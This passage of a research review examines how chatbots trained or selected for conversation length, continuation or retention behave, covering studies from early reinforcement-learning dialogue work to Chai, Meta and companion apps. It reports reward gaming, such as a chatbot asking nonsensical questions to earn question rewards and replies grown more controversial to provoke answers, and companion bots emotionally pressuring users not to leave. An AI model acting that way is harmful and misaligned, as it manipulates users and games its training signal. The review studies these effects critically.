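Under these rules, dialogues with the standard model lasted 2.68 messages on average. A model already adjusted to avoid generic replies reached 3.40, and further training with the three-part reward raised this to 4.48. Human judges compared simulated conversations from the last two models and preferred the one with further training 72% of the time, and the other 12%. When they saw single replies, they had almost no preference (40% against 36%). Length and quality therefore rose together, but in this experiment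 conversations ended once they became obviously redundant.

The rules did not prevent all redundancy. In one dialogue, the two speakers kept asking each other's name and age and answering "Daniel" and "Twelve". Each speaker's consecutive messages differed, so the rule about shared words did not apply. Real people would have left, but a simulated speaker stays until a rule ends the dialogue. Li and colleagues also noticed that the trained model tended to end its messages with a question. For instance, when asked for its full name, it replied by asking for the other speaker's.

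A later study, *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts* (2018), rewarded length directly, giving expected dialogue length a weight of 0.67 and relevance a weight of 0.33. It also ended simulated dialogues that became repetitive, which it measured by how similar neighbouring messages were in meaning. This check also misses repetition between messages that are further apart.

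A related experiment rewarded a chatbot for getting its simulated partner to write longer sentences. *Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes* (2021) reports that the partner's average sentence length rose from 3 words to 10. With another partner, the sentences became much longer still, but the chatbot's replies were so similar to each other that the researchers suspected a lack of variety. Because the experiment rewarded sentence length, it offers only suggestive evidence about conversation length.

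### Chatbots trained on rewards from real conversations

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, came closer to a direct test. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies, then trained new chatbots on this fixed set. The reward combined seven signals, including positive sentiment, laughter and the number of words the user typed. Conversation length had the smallest weight, about 0.12, and asking questions the largest, about 0.16.

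One chatbot, trained with no limit on how far its language could drift, learned to ask a question in every message and to use the maximum of 30 tokens each time. Much of what it wrote was nonsense, such as "where did you say to me?" The chatbot was clearly exploiting a reward, but that reward was for asking questions. A message earned half a point for a question word and another half for a question mark, whether or not the question made sense.

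Other versions paid a penalty for straying from the language of the original model. The researchers used this method to train eight chatbots on one signal each, and paid workers rated them after at least three turns. The total combines five seven-point scales:

| Signal used in training | Total rating | Diversity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Positive user sentiment | 15.40 | 3.23 |
| Asking questions | 14.71 | 3.31 |
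| Words typed by the user | 13.70 | 3.04 |
| Sentiment improving during the chat | 13.60 | 2.98 |
| Conversation length | 13.57 | 3.02 |
| Users' votes on replies | 13.00 | 2.91 |
| User laughter | 12.98 | 2.33 |
| Similarity to the user's message | 12.43 | 2.37 |

The chatbot trained on length came fifth of eight, but the margins of error, between 1.4 and 1.9 points, are too wide to separate it from most of the others. Its diversity rating was also about average, which gives no reason to think it had become especially repetitive. The chatbot rewarded for asking questions produced nonsense without the penalty but received the second-highest ratings with it, so a reward that a chatbot can exploit may still be useful if something else limits the exploitation.

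This was a weak test of training on length, though. The paper does not establish that the length-trained chatbot had longer conversations. Jaques and colleagues also divided the reward among replies in an odd way. In a conversation of length $N$, message $n$ received a reward of $\gamma^{N-n}N$, where $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. The paper lists a discount of 0.5 for training. If that value applies here, the opening message received about 0.02 in a 10-message conversation, compared with 0.5 in a 4-message conversation. Early replies would have received less in longer conversations, and most of the reward would have gone to replies near the point where the user left.

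The same group's *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* left length out of the reward, but the new chatbots still became repetitive. Paid workers rated the original language model 4.05 out of 7 for diversity, and the two best-rated models trained by reinforcement learning 2.65 and 2.30. The researchers suspect that a small dataset led the models to settle on a narrow range of replies that earned high rewards. Reward training can therefore cause repetition even when length is not a target.

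When they trained chatbots on single signals again, the one rewarded for repeating itself less had the highest total rating among them, 15.48. The original model scored higher, at 16.03, but the margins of error of about 2 points again overlap. The result still fits the idea that reducing redundancy is a better target than adding exchanges.

### Repetition and questions when nobody can leave

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller et al., 2019) measured more precisely how repetition and questions affect quality. Paid workers chatted with 28 versions of a chatbot, with more than 100 workers for each version. Every conversation lasted six turns, so the study shows what people liked but not what would have made them leave.

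The basic version often repeated itself. In automatic tests, about 47% of the word pairs it produced had already appeared in its earlier messages, compared with 5% for people. When See and colleagues reduced that share to below 1%, workers' average rating of how much they enjoyed the conversation rose from 2.35 to 2.89 on a four-point scale, far more than chance would explain. Other ratings, including how well the chatbot seemed to listen, also improved.

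The effect of questions was less clear:

| Share of replies with a question | Enjoyment (1–4) | Listening (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.92 | 3.29 |
| 17% | 2.94 | 3.32 |
| 49% | 2.88 | 3.37 |
| 66% | 3.07 | 3.23 |
| 80% | 2.90 | 3.12 |
| 99.5% | 2.84 | 3.18 |

Enjoyment peaked when about two-thirds of replies contained a question. This peak is uncertain, because with roughly 100 workers per version, the difference between the enjoyment scores of 3.07 and 2.84 is less than twice its standard error. Workers thought the chatbot listened best when about half of its replies contained a question.

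Only 11.9% of workers said that the version with a question in nearly every reply asked too many. See and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere, since the task was to get to know each other. But if ordinary users are similarly tolerant, a chatbot could ask far more questions than people enjoy before many complained.

### Personal questions that users may have wanted

Extra questions can also be what people like about a conversation. In *Let's Get Personal*, Bowden and Walker (2023) tested two kinds of question on Athena's users. One kind offered a choice, such as whether the user would rather own a lion or a gorilla. The other was hypothetical, such as which food the user would make healthy. Each question added two exchanges, one to ask it and one to discuss the answer.

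Bowden and Walker raise the redundancy objection themselves, writing that conversation has to be social, so a developer can't "artificially bloat" it by telling twenty jokes in a row. They also describe their questions as slightly game-like, which makes the questions similar to the games and quizzes that Amazon had banned in 2018, according to Khatri and colleagues.

They conclude that the questions improved both ratings and length, but the randomised comparison doesn't show this. Athena used the questions with 75% of users and left them out for the rest. These are the results for the "would you rather" questions, in conversations of more than six exchanges:

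| Conversations | Number | Average rating | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version without the questions | 232 | 3.78 | 22.1 |
| Version with the questions, all conversations | 763 | 3.71 | 22.5 |
| – at least one question asked | 313 | 3.94 | 37.4 |
| – at least two | 111 | 4.27 | 58.3 |
| – at least three | 51 | 4.38 | 71.8 |
| – none (calculated from the other rows) | 450 | 3.55 | 12.1 |

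The first two rows are the fair comparison, and they barely differ. The improvement appears only when Bowden and Walker compare conversations that contained questions with all conversations in the other version. People who left early never heard a question, so this comparison excludes many short, poorly rated conversations from one side only. Athena could also ask only one question of each kind per topic, so a conversation with three questions of the same kind had to cover at least three topics. The number of questions correlated with length at 0.82, but longer conversations would be expected to contain more questions even if the questions had no effect.

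The trial of the hypothetical questions was larger and had the same result. Ratings averaged 3.70 with the questions and 3.72 without, and conversations averaged 21.9 and 21.0 exchanges. The true average gain in ratings could still be up to about 0.1 points. Because only 41% of conversations in the version with the questions included one, the gain for people who heard one could be as much as a quarter of a point.

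The study contains other evidence that users welcomed personal questions. About 88% of the 5,113 questions that Athena asked over 22 days received an answer that let the conversation stay on topic. When Athena asked how it could be more interesting, several people suggested more personal questions. A question that looks redundant can also be useful. In one sample conversation, the user told Athena they had been swimming. Athena later asked what they normally did for fun, and the user said they played chess. But Walker and colleagues' examples of complaints to Athena include "you ask a lot of questions".

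Researchers could improve the analysis by recording when the version without the questions could have asked one. They could then compare users of the two versions who had reached the same point, so that early departures would not favour either version.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to warn against treating length as good or bad in itself. The 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* notes that banking customers want quick solutions, but short replies can be counterproductive in social chat. It concludes that developers can't optimise length just by choosing a number of turns.

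More recent work, mainly on assistants, tests whether extra exchanges are useful. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes measures of whether additional turns help the user or cause confusion. It also covers AskBench and ClarifyMT-Bench, two benchmarks that score whether a model asked for clarification, what it asked and whether it stopped at the right time.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) goes further and counts each clarifying turn against the model. It penalizes redundant questions, as well as questions that sound natural but don't help establish which of several things the user might mean. It also records how often a model is still asking questions when it reaches the turn limit and the benchmark forces it to answer. A chatbot that had learned to delay its answers would do badly on these measures even if it never repeated a phrase.

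None of these tests trains a chatbot to increase conversation length and then checks for redundant replies, so they don't show whether current models would learn to give them. The tests also depend on the user having a definite goal. Users may have no such goal in open-ended chat, where a benchmark of this kind can't determine whether a question, such as one asking the user to choose between a lion and a gorilla, was worth asking.

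## What happened when deployed chatbots were optimised to keep users replying

Two research groups have used logs from deployed chatbots to select replies that would keep users talking. Researchers at Meta and New York University selected replies that users were likely to answer. These were more often controversial than the chatbot's usual replies, and people did not prefer them. Chai Research, which runs a chat app, found that selecting replies to keep users talking lengthened conversations and brought more users back a month later. But selecting replies that users would not ask the chatbot to regenerate increased the number of returning users by about twice as much, and hardly changed conversation length.

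### BlenderBot: selecting replies that users would answer

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used public logs from BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta had put online. The logs run from August 2022 to January 2023 and contain 3.1 million chatbot replies and as many user messages. The researchers wanted to learn from these conversations without asking anyone for a rating, so they judged each reply by what the user did next.

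The simplest label, "replied", counted a chatbot reply as good if the user sent another message and bad if the user left. Other labels required the next message to have at least 5 words, at least 20 words, or at least 5 words and a tone that existing sentiment software classed as positive or joyful. For each label, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far whether a possible reply would count as good. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies to the same message, and the classifier picked the one with the highest score. Choosing among these candidates was harder than the test of Alana's ranker, where the bad reply usually came from a different conversation.

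Paid workers compared each selected reply with BlenderBot's usual one, with five workers voting on each pair. Their instructions described a good reply as sensible, engaging and friendly. A language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, then labelled the replies for behaviours such as seeking information or being unfriendly. In the table, "preference" is the share of comparisons won by the selected reply minus the share won by the usual reply.

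| How the reply was selected | Preference, in points | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot's usual reply | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Most probable wording, no user data | +3.0 | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| User will reply | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Next message has 20 or more words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Next message has 5 or more words | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
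| 5 or more words, positive or neutral | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 or more words, positive | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 or more words, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting chatbot messages that users were likely to answer did not improve on the usual messages, and it raised the share of controversial ones from 17% to 24.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial messages may provoke the user into answering once more, which would fit the increase, but they did not test this. Selecting for joyful messages halved the share of controversial ones, and workers preferred the results by 9.5 points.

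"Replied" may have done badly partly because it barely distinguished one candidate reply from another. BlenderBot's usual replies already had an average score of 0.957 out of 1, and choosing among 20 candidates raised this to 0.999. If the scores are close to true probabilities, users would have answered nearly all the candidates, so the classifier was choosing on very small differences that may have had little to do with quality.

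### How reliable the BlenderBot differences are

The comparisons are small. The preference figure for "replied" comes from 100 pairs and has a standard error of about 8 points, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible. The 12-point gain for messages of 20 or more words comes from 200 pairs and is about twice its standard error. The researchers collected the second hundred comparisons only for signals that had done well in the first hundred, which probably makes those signals look slightly better than they are.

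Part of the gain also comes simply from choosing among 20 candidates. When workers directly compared replies selected to draw 20-word answers with the most probable replies, the selected replies led by 7.5 points instead of 12. Replies selected to draw joyful answers led by 4 points.

The behaviour figures appear to come from 200 replies for each method. If so, the rise in controversial replies under "replied" is a little less than two standard errors. The rise in unfriendly replies, from 9% to 12.5%, is only about one standard error and could easily be chance, although the figure for 20-word messages is also 12.5%. The difference between selecting for a reply (24.5% controversial) and selecting for joy (8.5%) is more than four standard errors. The evidence that the choice of signal matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence that selecting for replies made BlenderBot more hostile.

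The language model's labels matched the researchers' own in more than 90% of cases. Labelling errors that affected all the methods equally would make the differences look smaller, so they are unlikely to have produced the pattern.

A more basic limit is that Pang and colleagues never put the modified chatbot back online. Workers judged single replies to recorded conversations, so the study doesn't show whether real users would have answered more often or talked for longer.

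### Long messages and long conversations

Selecting for messages of 20 or more words gave the highest preference score, but it rewards long messages rather than long conversations. A 30-word complaint would count in the chatbot's favour even if the user then left, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a long message may be a tirade. If a user answered "yes" or "not really" for forty exchanges, every answer would count against the chatbot.

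The researchers describe the reply and message-length signals as approximations of conversation length. They also trained a classifier to predict length itself, specifically whether at least 2, 3, 5 or 10 more user messages would follow a reply. Its best accuracy was 0.587, compared with 0.5 for guessing if good and bad examples were equally common. Restricting the data to longer conversations didn't raise accuracy above 0.6, so they dropped the signal. The study therefore did not test training on conversation length, although its abstract reports a result for "conversation length".

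That failure suggests that a single reply is a very weak predictor of how much longer a user will stay, as one would expect if most of the variation in length comes from chance and differences between users. Shalyminov and colleagues had trained Alana's ranker on the length of whole conversations, with apparent success, but they tested it on an easier task.

In the table, the share of replies that sought information rose from 32.5% to 47.5% under "replied". Most of that increase may have nothing to do with user feedback, because the share reached 43% when the researchers simply took the most probable wording. The rest could reflect a chatbot learning to ask questions to keep people talking. Off-topic requests for information rose from 3% to 5% under "replied", and to 8% under three of the other signals. Pang and colleagues think slightly irrelevant questions could keep users engaged.

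Extra questions don't necessarily lengthen a conversation. *Alquist 2.0* (2020) describes a live test in the Alexa Prize. The Czech team gave half of users an opening with three topics and the other half one with eight, adding questions about family, holiday plans, work, pets and other socialbots. The team expected longer conversations, but all its measures were nearly identical for the two groups, which had 906 and 883 rated dialogues. The longer opening seems to have replaced other conversation rather than added to it.

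### How Chai trained on continuation

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested their chatbots on live users. They worked with Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Their main measure was mean conversation length, the average number of user messages per session. They call it a proxy for engagement and assume that captivated users talk for longer and are more likely to return.

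Chai labelled replies by how close they came to the end of a conversation. In a conversation with $N$ chatbot replies, the label for reply $i$ is

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \le N-K \\ 0 & \text{if } i > N-K \end{cases}$$

so the last $K$ replies are bad and all earlier ones are good. If a conversation has 12 replies and $K$ is 2, the first ten are good and the last two are bad. Alana's method would have given all twelve the same label. With $K = 1$, a model trained on these labels estimates the chance that the user continues after a given reply, which is one minus the stopping probability.

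These labels have obvious errors. A dull reply in the middle of a conversation counts as good, and a friendly goodbye counts as bad. Chai relied on data from 50 million partial conversations to average out such errors, but averaging doesn't remove the incentive for redundant replies.

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which Chai had trained further on novels. It normally wrote four candidate replies to each user message, and a smaller reward model scored them and chose the highest. The researchers randomly assigned users to a version with or without the reward model and usually measured conversation length over the next twelve hours.

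| Change | Effect on mean conversation length |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training data for the reward model | +11.4 points |
| Reward model ten times larger | +5.0 points |
| 8 candidate replies instead of 4 | +6.9% |
| 16 candidate replies instead of 4 | +13.6% |
| 1 second of added delay | −3.0% |
| 2 seconds of added delay | −6.1% |

The first two rows show the change in the percentage improvement that the reward model gave over having none. With a reward model trained on 24 million examples, conversations were about 50% longer than with no reward model. Setting $K$ to 2 worked better than setting it to 1, and higher values gave no further benefit.

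The delay results are useful because Irvine and colleagues added the delay artificially. Conversations became about 6% shorter when users had to wait two more seconds, which nearly cancels the gain from choosing among eight candidate replies instead of four. This is partly why they kept to four. The result fits Chen and colleagues' later findings on slow replies from ordinary assistants.

### What Chai's average leaves out

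A few very long conversations can dominate an average. On 25 October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 0.1% had more than 5,000. Those longest conversations alone add at least five messages to the average. Irvine and colleagues found that the distribution roughly follows a power law with a slope of −1.8, and noted that its variance is undefined. A power law with that slope has no finite mean either, so a larger sample would not make the average stabilise.

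To make the measure more stable, the researchers averaged only conversations of at most 100 messages. This rule appears in an appendix and presumably applies to the results in the main text. Under it, a conversation that grows from 90 messages to 110 is excluded, which lowers the average. The reported gains are for short and medium conversations and don't cover those that last for hours.

Chai's pricing also affected conversation length. Users who didn't pay could send at most 70 messages a day, and the distribution has a spike at 70 because some of them used all 70 in one conversation. The limit ended those conversations, so their last replies received a bad label regardless of their quality.

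### Thirty days of length and retention

Retention is the share of users who come back after a set number of days. Irvine and colleagues consider it the overall measure that companies want to raise, but measuring it takes a month, and every user has to stay with the same version throughout. So they normally tested retention only for reward models that had already produced longer conversations than the previous best.

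One thirty-day experiment compared three reward models and a version without one, running them side by side, each with its own group of new users. The first model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button to regenerate it, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Retention on day 30 |
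|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All three reward models increased both conversation length and retention compared with the version without a reward model, but the one that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. For each 1% of added length, retention rose by about 0.5% with the model that predicted continuation, 7% with the one that predicted no regeneration, and 1.8% with the one that predicted both. A developer can't infer the gain in retention from the gain in length when the ratio between them varies this much.

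Chai's usual procedure would probably have missed the model that improved retention the most. That model raised conversation length by 3.6%, so it would have failed a test that accepted only models with record conversation lengths. Yet it improved retention twice as much as the model that raised length by 23.6%.

It isn't clear why the regeneration model did so well. Users regenerated slightly fewer replies with the continuation model, which counts against the natural explanation that the regeneration model avoided replies users disliked. Neither conversation length nor the regeneration rate therefore explains the order of the three models. Perhaps the regeneration model avoided the worst replies, which users remembered the next day, while the continuation model avoided only those that made them stop at once. The published averages aren't enough to test this.

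The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points. If these are standard errors, the difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is about twice its standard error, and the difference between 24.7% and 30.3% could easily be due to chance. The result is suggestive and needs repeating, ideally with more than three reward models.

The paper's abstract makes the relationship between conversation length and retention look simpler than it is. It reports conversations up to 70% longer, which "translates to" a rise in retention of over 30%, but the model with the 30.3% rise had conversations only 16.8% longer.

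### Why returning users may not be satisfied users

Retention should fall if a chatbot wastes people's time, as XiaoIce's developers argued. But people also return out of habit or because they have nobody else to talk to. A user who gets a satisfying story in a week and then deletes the app lowers retention. Chai's daily message limit complicates the measure further, because free users who run out of messages mid-story have to come back later to finish it.

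The thirty-day experiment offers no direct check on satisfaction. Chai asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, but Irvine and colleagues don't report whether ratings rose in any of the three groups. Ratings would have been a crude measure anyway, because 84% of them were already four stars.

In a separate test, Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on users' ratings. A model that predicted three or more stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted the top rating of four stars lengthened them by 1.2% (±2.5 points). They conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking out the best ones, which would also fit the success of the regeneration model.

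The paper also doesn't examine what the selected replies were like, so it can't show whether Chai's longer conversations contained more provocation or needless questions. VoiceRank's summary of a sponsored podcast with Chai's founder and engineers mentions chatbots that learn to end every message with a question when trained for engagement, but gives no figures.

Chai has a commercial interest in these results because longer conversations bring more free users to the message limit, where they must pay to continue. The company's *Applied Research* page lists "monetization and engagement" as measures that rise when Chai improves its AI, and its blog repeats the claim of 30% better retention. This interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, and Chai released the conversations and labels used for training. However, outsiders can't repeat the live tests, and the paper doesn't report the absolute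 share of users who returned.

The paper is also unfinished. Some results have "X%" where a number should be, one sentence refers to "section X", and a note to add an explanation is still in the text. The printed formula for the labels puts one reply in both the good and the bad group. The main tables are complete, but the study is best treated as a preliminary company report.

### Chai's later measure

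Chai's next large study replaced both measures with time spent in the app as its main objective. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write that retention "may not perfectly align" with what they really care about. They describe the new measure as the average time per visiting user, but their formula takes the share of the original group that is active at a given moment, so people who have left for good stay in the denominator. The measure therefore combines how many people return with how long they stay.

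The study compared single models with a "blended" chatbot that picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. Over thirty days of live tests, the blended chatbot beat GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model, on both retention and time spent. Each group had at least 10,000 users according to the paper's text, but 5,000 according to a figure caption.

Retention and time spent again gave different results for Vicuna, one of the three small models. Its retention started below that of the comparison model but then declined more slowly than that of any other chatbot in Lu and colleagues' study, while its score for time spent was almost the same as the comparison model's.

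### Zo: long sessions and frequent visits

Evidence from Microsoft's Zo, a North American relative of XiaoIce, concerns individual users rather than versions of a chatbot. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) analysed the complete chat logs of 2,000 of the roughly one million people who talked to Zo between October 2016 and October 2017. As with XiaoIce, a session ended after 30 minutes of silence. Nobody trained Zo on these logs to lengthen conversations, so the study shows only how conversation length correlated with return visits.

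Users in the top tenth for average exchanges per session had fewer sessions than average, and those in the top tenth for number of sessions had shorter sessions. The sizes of these differences appear only in a chart, but Brinkman and Grudin see a problem for designers, who may have to choose between encouraging long conversations and encouraging people to come back.

The averages for different kinds of user are less discouraging. Judges read each person's log and assigned a main motivation for talking to Zo:

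| Main motivation | Average sessions | Average exchanges per session |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games and using other skills | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Testing the chatbot | 3.4 | 21.1 |
| Conversation | 4.0 | 17.7 |
| Verbal abuse | 4.6 | 12.3 |
| Trolling | 4.7 | 18.9 |
| Adult | 5.1 | 24.1 |
| Companionship | 8.8 | 18.5 |
| – of which friendship | 12.2 | 22.8 |

Across the seven main groups, the number of sessions and their length have a weak positive correlation of about 0.27. People looking for friendship had both more sessions than average and longer ones. A smaller group within the adult category, who treated Zo as a girlfriend, averaged 10.2 sessions of 40.4 exchanges. Long sessions and frequent visits can go together, although they didn't for the most extreme users.

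Statistical noise could explain part of the pattern among those extreme users. If every user had a 5% chance of stopping after each exchange, someone with a single session would have about an 8% chance of averaging 50 exchanges or more. Someone with ten sessions would have less than one chance in a thousand, because long and short sessions average out. The top tenth of users by average length would therefore include many with few sessions, even if long sessions discouraged nobody from returning.

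The most frequent visitors may have had shorter sessions because of how Microsoft counted sessions. A break of more than half an hour started a new one, so a 60-message chat with Zo counted as one session if the person finished it in one sitting, but as four sessions averaging 15 messages if she took three such breaks. Some of the trade-off between visiting often and having long sessions may therefore come from people's schedules.

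Zo remembered almost nothing between sessions, which may also have affected the result. Brinkman and Grudin mention people who confided in Zo and found a day later that it had forgotten everything. A long, personal conversation would then make the next visit more disappointing. They acknowledge that their correlational data can't show whether long conversations drive people away, and the result may not carry over to a chatbot with a memory.

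The Zo logs also show that people can talk to a chatbot at length without enjoying its company. Trolls, who wanted to trick Zo into saying something offensive, averaged slightly more exchanges per session than people who came for conversation. During one six-day attack, more than 900 trolls sent almost 200,000 messages, or about 200 each. Some abusive users kept cursing whether or not Zo answered. Training a chatbot on such logs to prolong conversations would partly train it to keep trolls talking.

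### Later tests at Meta and elsewhere

Meta has since tried using whether users continue a conversation as a training signal in a much larger product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a language model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. One auxiliary model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of the chatbot's reply. Its scores generally agreed with those of a model trained on annotators' preferences.

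Even so, Meta did not reward the chatbot directly for continuation or thumbs-up reactions, because it could exploit both. The share of positive signals differed between kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model could score well by using the kind of chat instead of the quality of the reply. The reward models also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier, a problem See and Manning had found with Chirpy Cardinal. Meta used the signals only to help rank candidate replies for training data.

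The reward model trained on user conversations scored Version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50–65%. In the live test, however, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. This failure came from over-optimising against a preference model, so it is not direct evidence against optimising for continuation, but the researchers cite it as a reason not to train directly on user signals.

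Seven of the eight versions released to the public did better than their predecessors in week-long live tests. Nie and colleagues measured "breadth", roughly how regularly people used the characters, and "depth", the amount of use among those who used them at all. Neither measures whether people were glad they had spent the time. Version 11 raised depth by 18.2% and breadth by 4.5%, while version 14 raised depth by 11.2% and breadth by 8.8%.

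Optimising for a different signal had the opposite side effect to optimising for conversation length. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's assistant to earn heart-shaped "love" reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages, often at the end of a conversation. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for these reactions received 28% more of them. But too much of this training produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

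Han and colleagues chose love reactions partly because they correlated with retention. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with a love reaction was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. People who like the assistant from the start would probably both react more and return more, which could explain the correlation.

Some developers now select directly for return visits. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI chooses instructions for Ash, its mental-health chatbot. The company first rules out any version that does worse on tests of safety or sycophancy, then picks the one that most improves the share of users who return the next day. Engagement and user ratings are secondary measures. The safety tests address a risk that retention alone would miss, but next-day return is still an ambiguous measure for a mental-health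 chatbot, since users may come back because the conversation helped or because it didn't.

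## Conversation length in today's assistants and companion chatbots

Chatbots built on large language models can keep a conversation going almost indefinitely, but studies from 2024 to 2026 give little reason to think that people who talk to them longer are more satisfied. In one experiment, a chatbot that answered a goodbye by promising to say one more thing kept people in the chat six times as long as one that just said goodbye. In a repeat of the experiment, people who got the promise did not expect to enjoy continuing more than people who didn't get it. In a four-week study of 981 people, those who chose to use ChatGPT more scored worse on measures such as loneliness and emotional dependence, although the study can't show that the extra use caused this.

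Conversations are now rarely short because the chatbot has run out of material. Chirpy Cardinal seemed to run out, but a large language model can respond to almost any remark, so length now depends more often on whether the user thinks another exchange is worth having. People still leave when they have their answer, and the 2026 study of response times found that slow replies still put them off. The newer studies don't correlate the length of ordinary conversations with user ratings, so they can't show whether the Alexa Prize correlations still hold.

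### Up to seven questions before an answer

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, set the length of each conversation instead of leaving it to the user. They built two chatbots on GPT-4. The first answered a question immediately, while the second asked three, five or seven follow-up questions, one at a time, so that its answer came in the fourth, sixth or eighth exchange. Twenty-four people, mostly university students, each put three questions to one chatbot and three to the other. Eight people used each version of the second chatbot.

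The questions came from the Reddit forum AskReddit, and annotators in an earlier study had scored how well each one suited a conversation. "Recommendation for a vacuum cleaner?" scored high, presumably because a good answer depends on the person's home and budget, while "What is a newsstand?" scored low. Participants rated each conversation from 1 to 5, and nine crowd workers then read and rated each one.

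| Follow-up questions before the answer | Participants' satisfaction, conversational questions | Participants' satisfaction, simple questions | Participants' rating of helpfulness, conversational questions | Readers' rating of helpfulness, conversational questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | 4.36 | 3.57 | 3.96 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 4.13 | 3.44 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 4.20 | 3.86 | 4.08 |
| 7 | 4.33 | 4.17 | 4.25 | 3.89 |

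Readers rated the answers to conversational questions less helpful with seven follow-up questions than with five, with the average falling from 4.08 to 3.89, and they noticed more repetition. But the people who had held these conversations gave the seven-question version their highest scores for both helpfulness and satisfaction. For simple questions, they were most satisfied when the chatbot answered immediately.

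The disagreement has plausible explanations. Someone who has described her situation over seven messages can tell whether the final advice fits it, while a reader sees only a long exchange before an answer. Huang and colleagues estimated that a crowd worker would need 70 seconds to read and rate a conversation, which leaves little time for a long one. But participants may have valued the answer more because they had worked for it.

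The differences may also be mostly chance. Of the 30 possible comparisons between versions in the participants' ratings, two looked significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. Of the 72 in the readers' ratings, seven looked significant, and chance would produce three or four. The satisfaction score of 4.33 comes from only 12 conversations. The direct comparison of the two chatbots adds to the doubt, because participants tended to prefer the one that asked questions, but this preference was strongest in the group that got three questions, where satisfaction was lower than with immediate answers.

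People who liked the longest version could still find some of its questions unnecessary. Participants rated the number of conversational questions from 1 (not enough) to 5 (too many), giving the seven-question version 3.75 and the five-question version 2.71. Several said that their preference depended on whether they were in a hurry.

Huang and colleagues conclude that no single number of exchanges is best, because better questions can make a conversation shorter. Their experiment is weak evidence for that view, but it does rule out the possibility that satisfied users simply chose to keep talking. Participants had to answer every follow-up question to finish the task, so their higher satisfaction at seven questions can't have caused the extra length.

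### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Their makers have a stronger commercial reason than most assistant makers to want long conversations, since many of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, write that many of these apps have session lengths rivalling those of gaming platforms but lose a lot of their users in the long run. If so, long sessions and high retention do not go together in this market, just as they did not in Chai's thirty-day experiment.

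The researchers studied the moment when a user says goodbye, because a goodbye is a clearer sign that the user wants to leave than the number of exchanges is. They sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o wrote the user's messages for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

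| App | Replies with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, demanded an answer, or mentioned something the user would miss by leaving. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot acted as if the user couldn't leave without its permission, for instance by grabbing the user's arm in role-play.

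These replies came after only four exchanges, so they don't depend on a long relationship. But the audit doesn't show that the companies designed them, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they come from training, developers' instructions or a side effect of adjusting the model. The researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, and a character written to be possessive will respond possessively when a user says goodbye.

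Flourish, the one app without such replies, focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation. Its example shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without trying to prolong the conversation, but one app isn't enough to tell whether this is due to its purpose or its business model.

### How much longer people stayed

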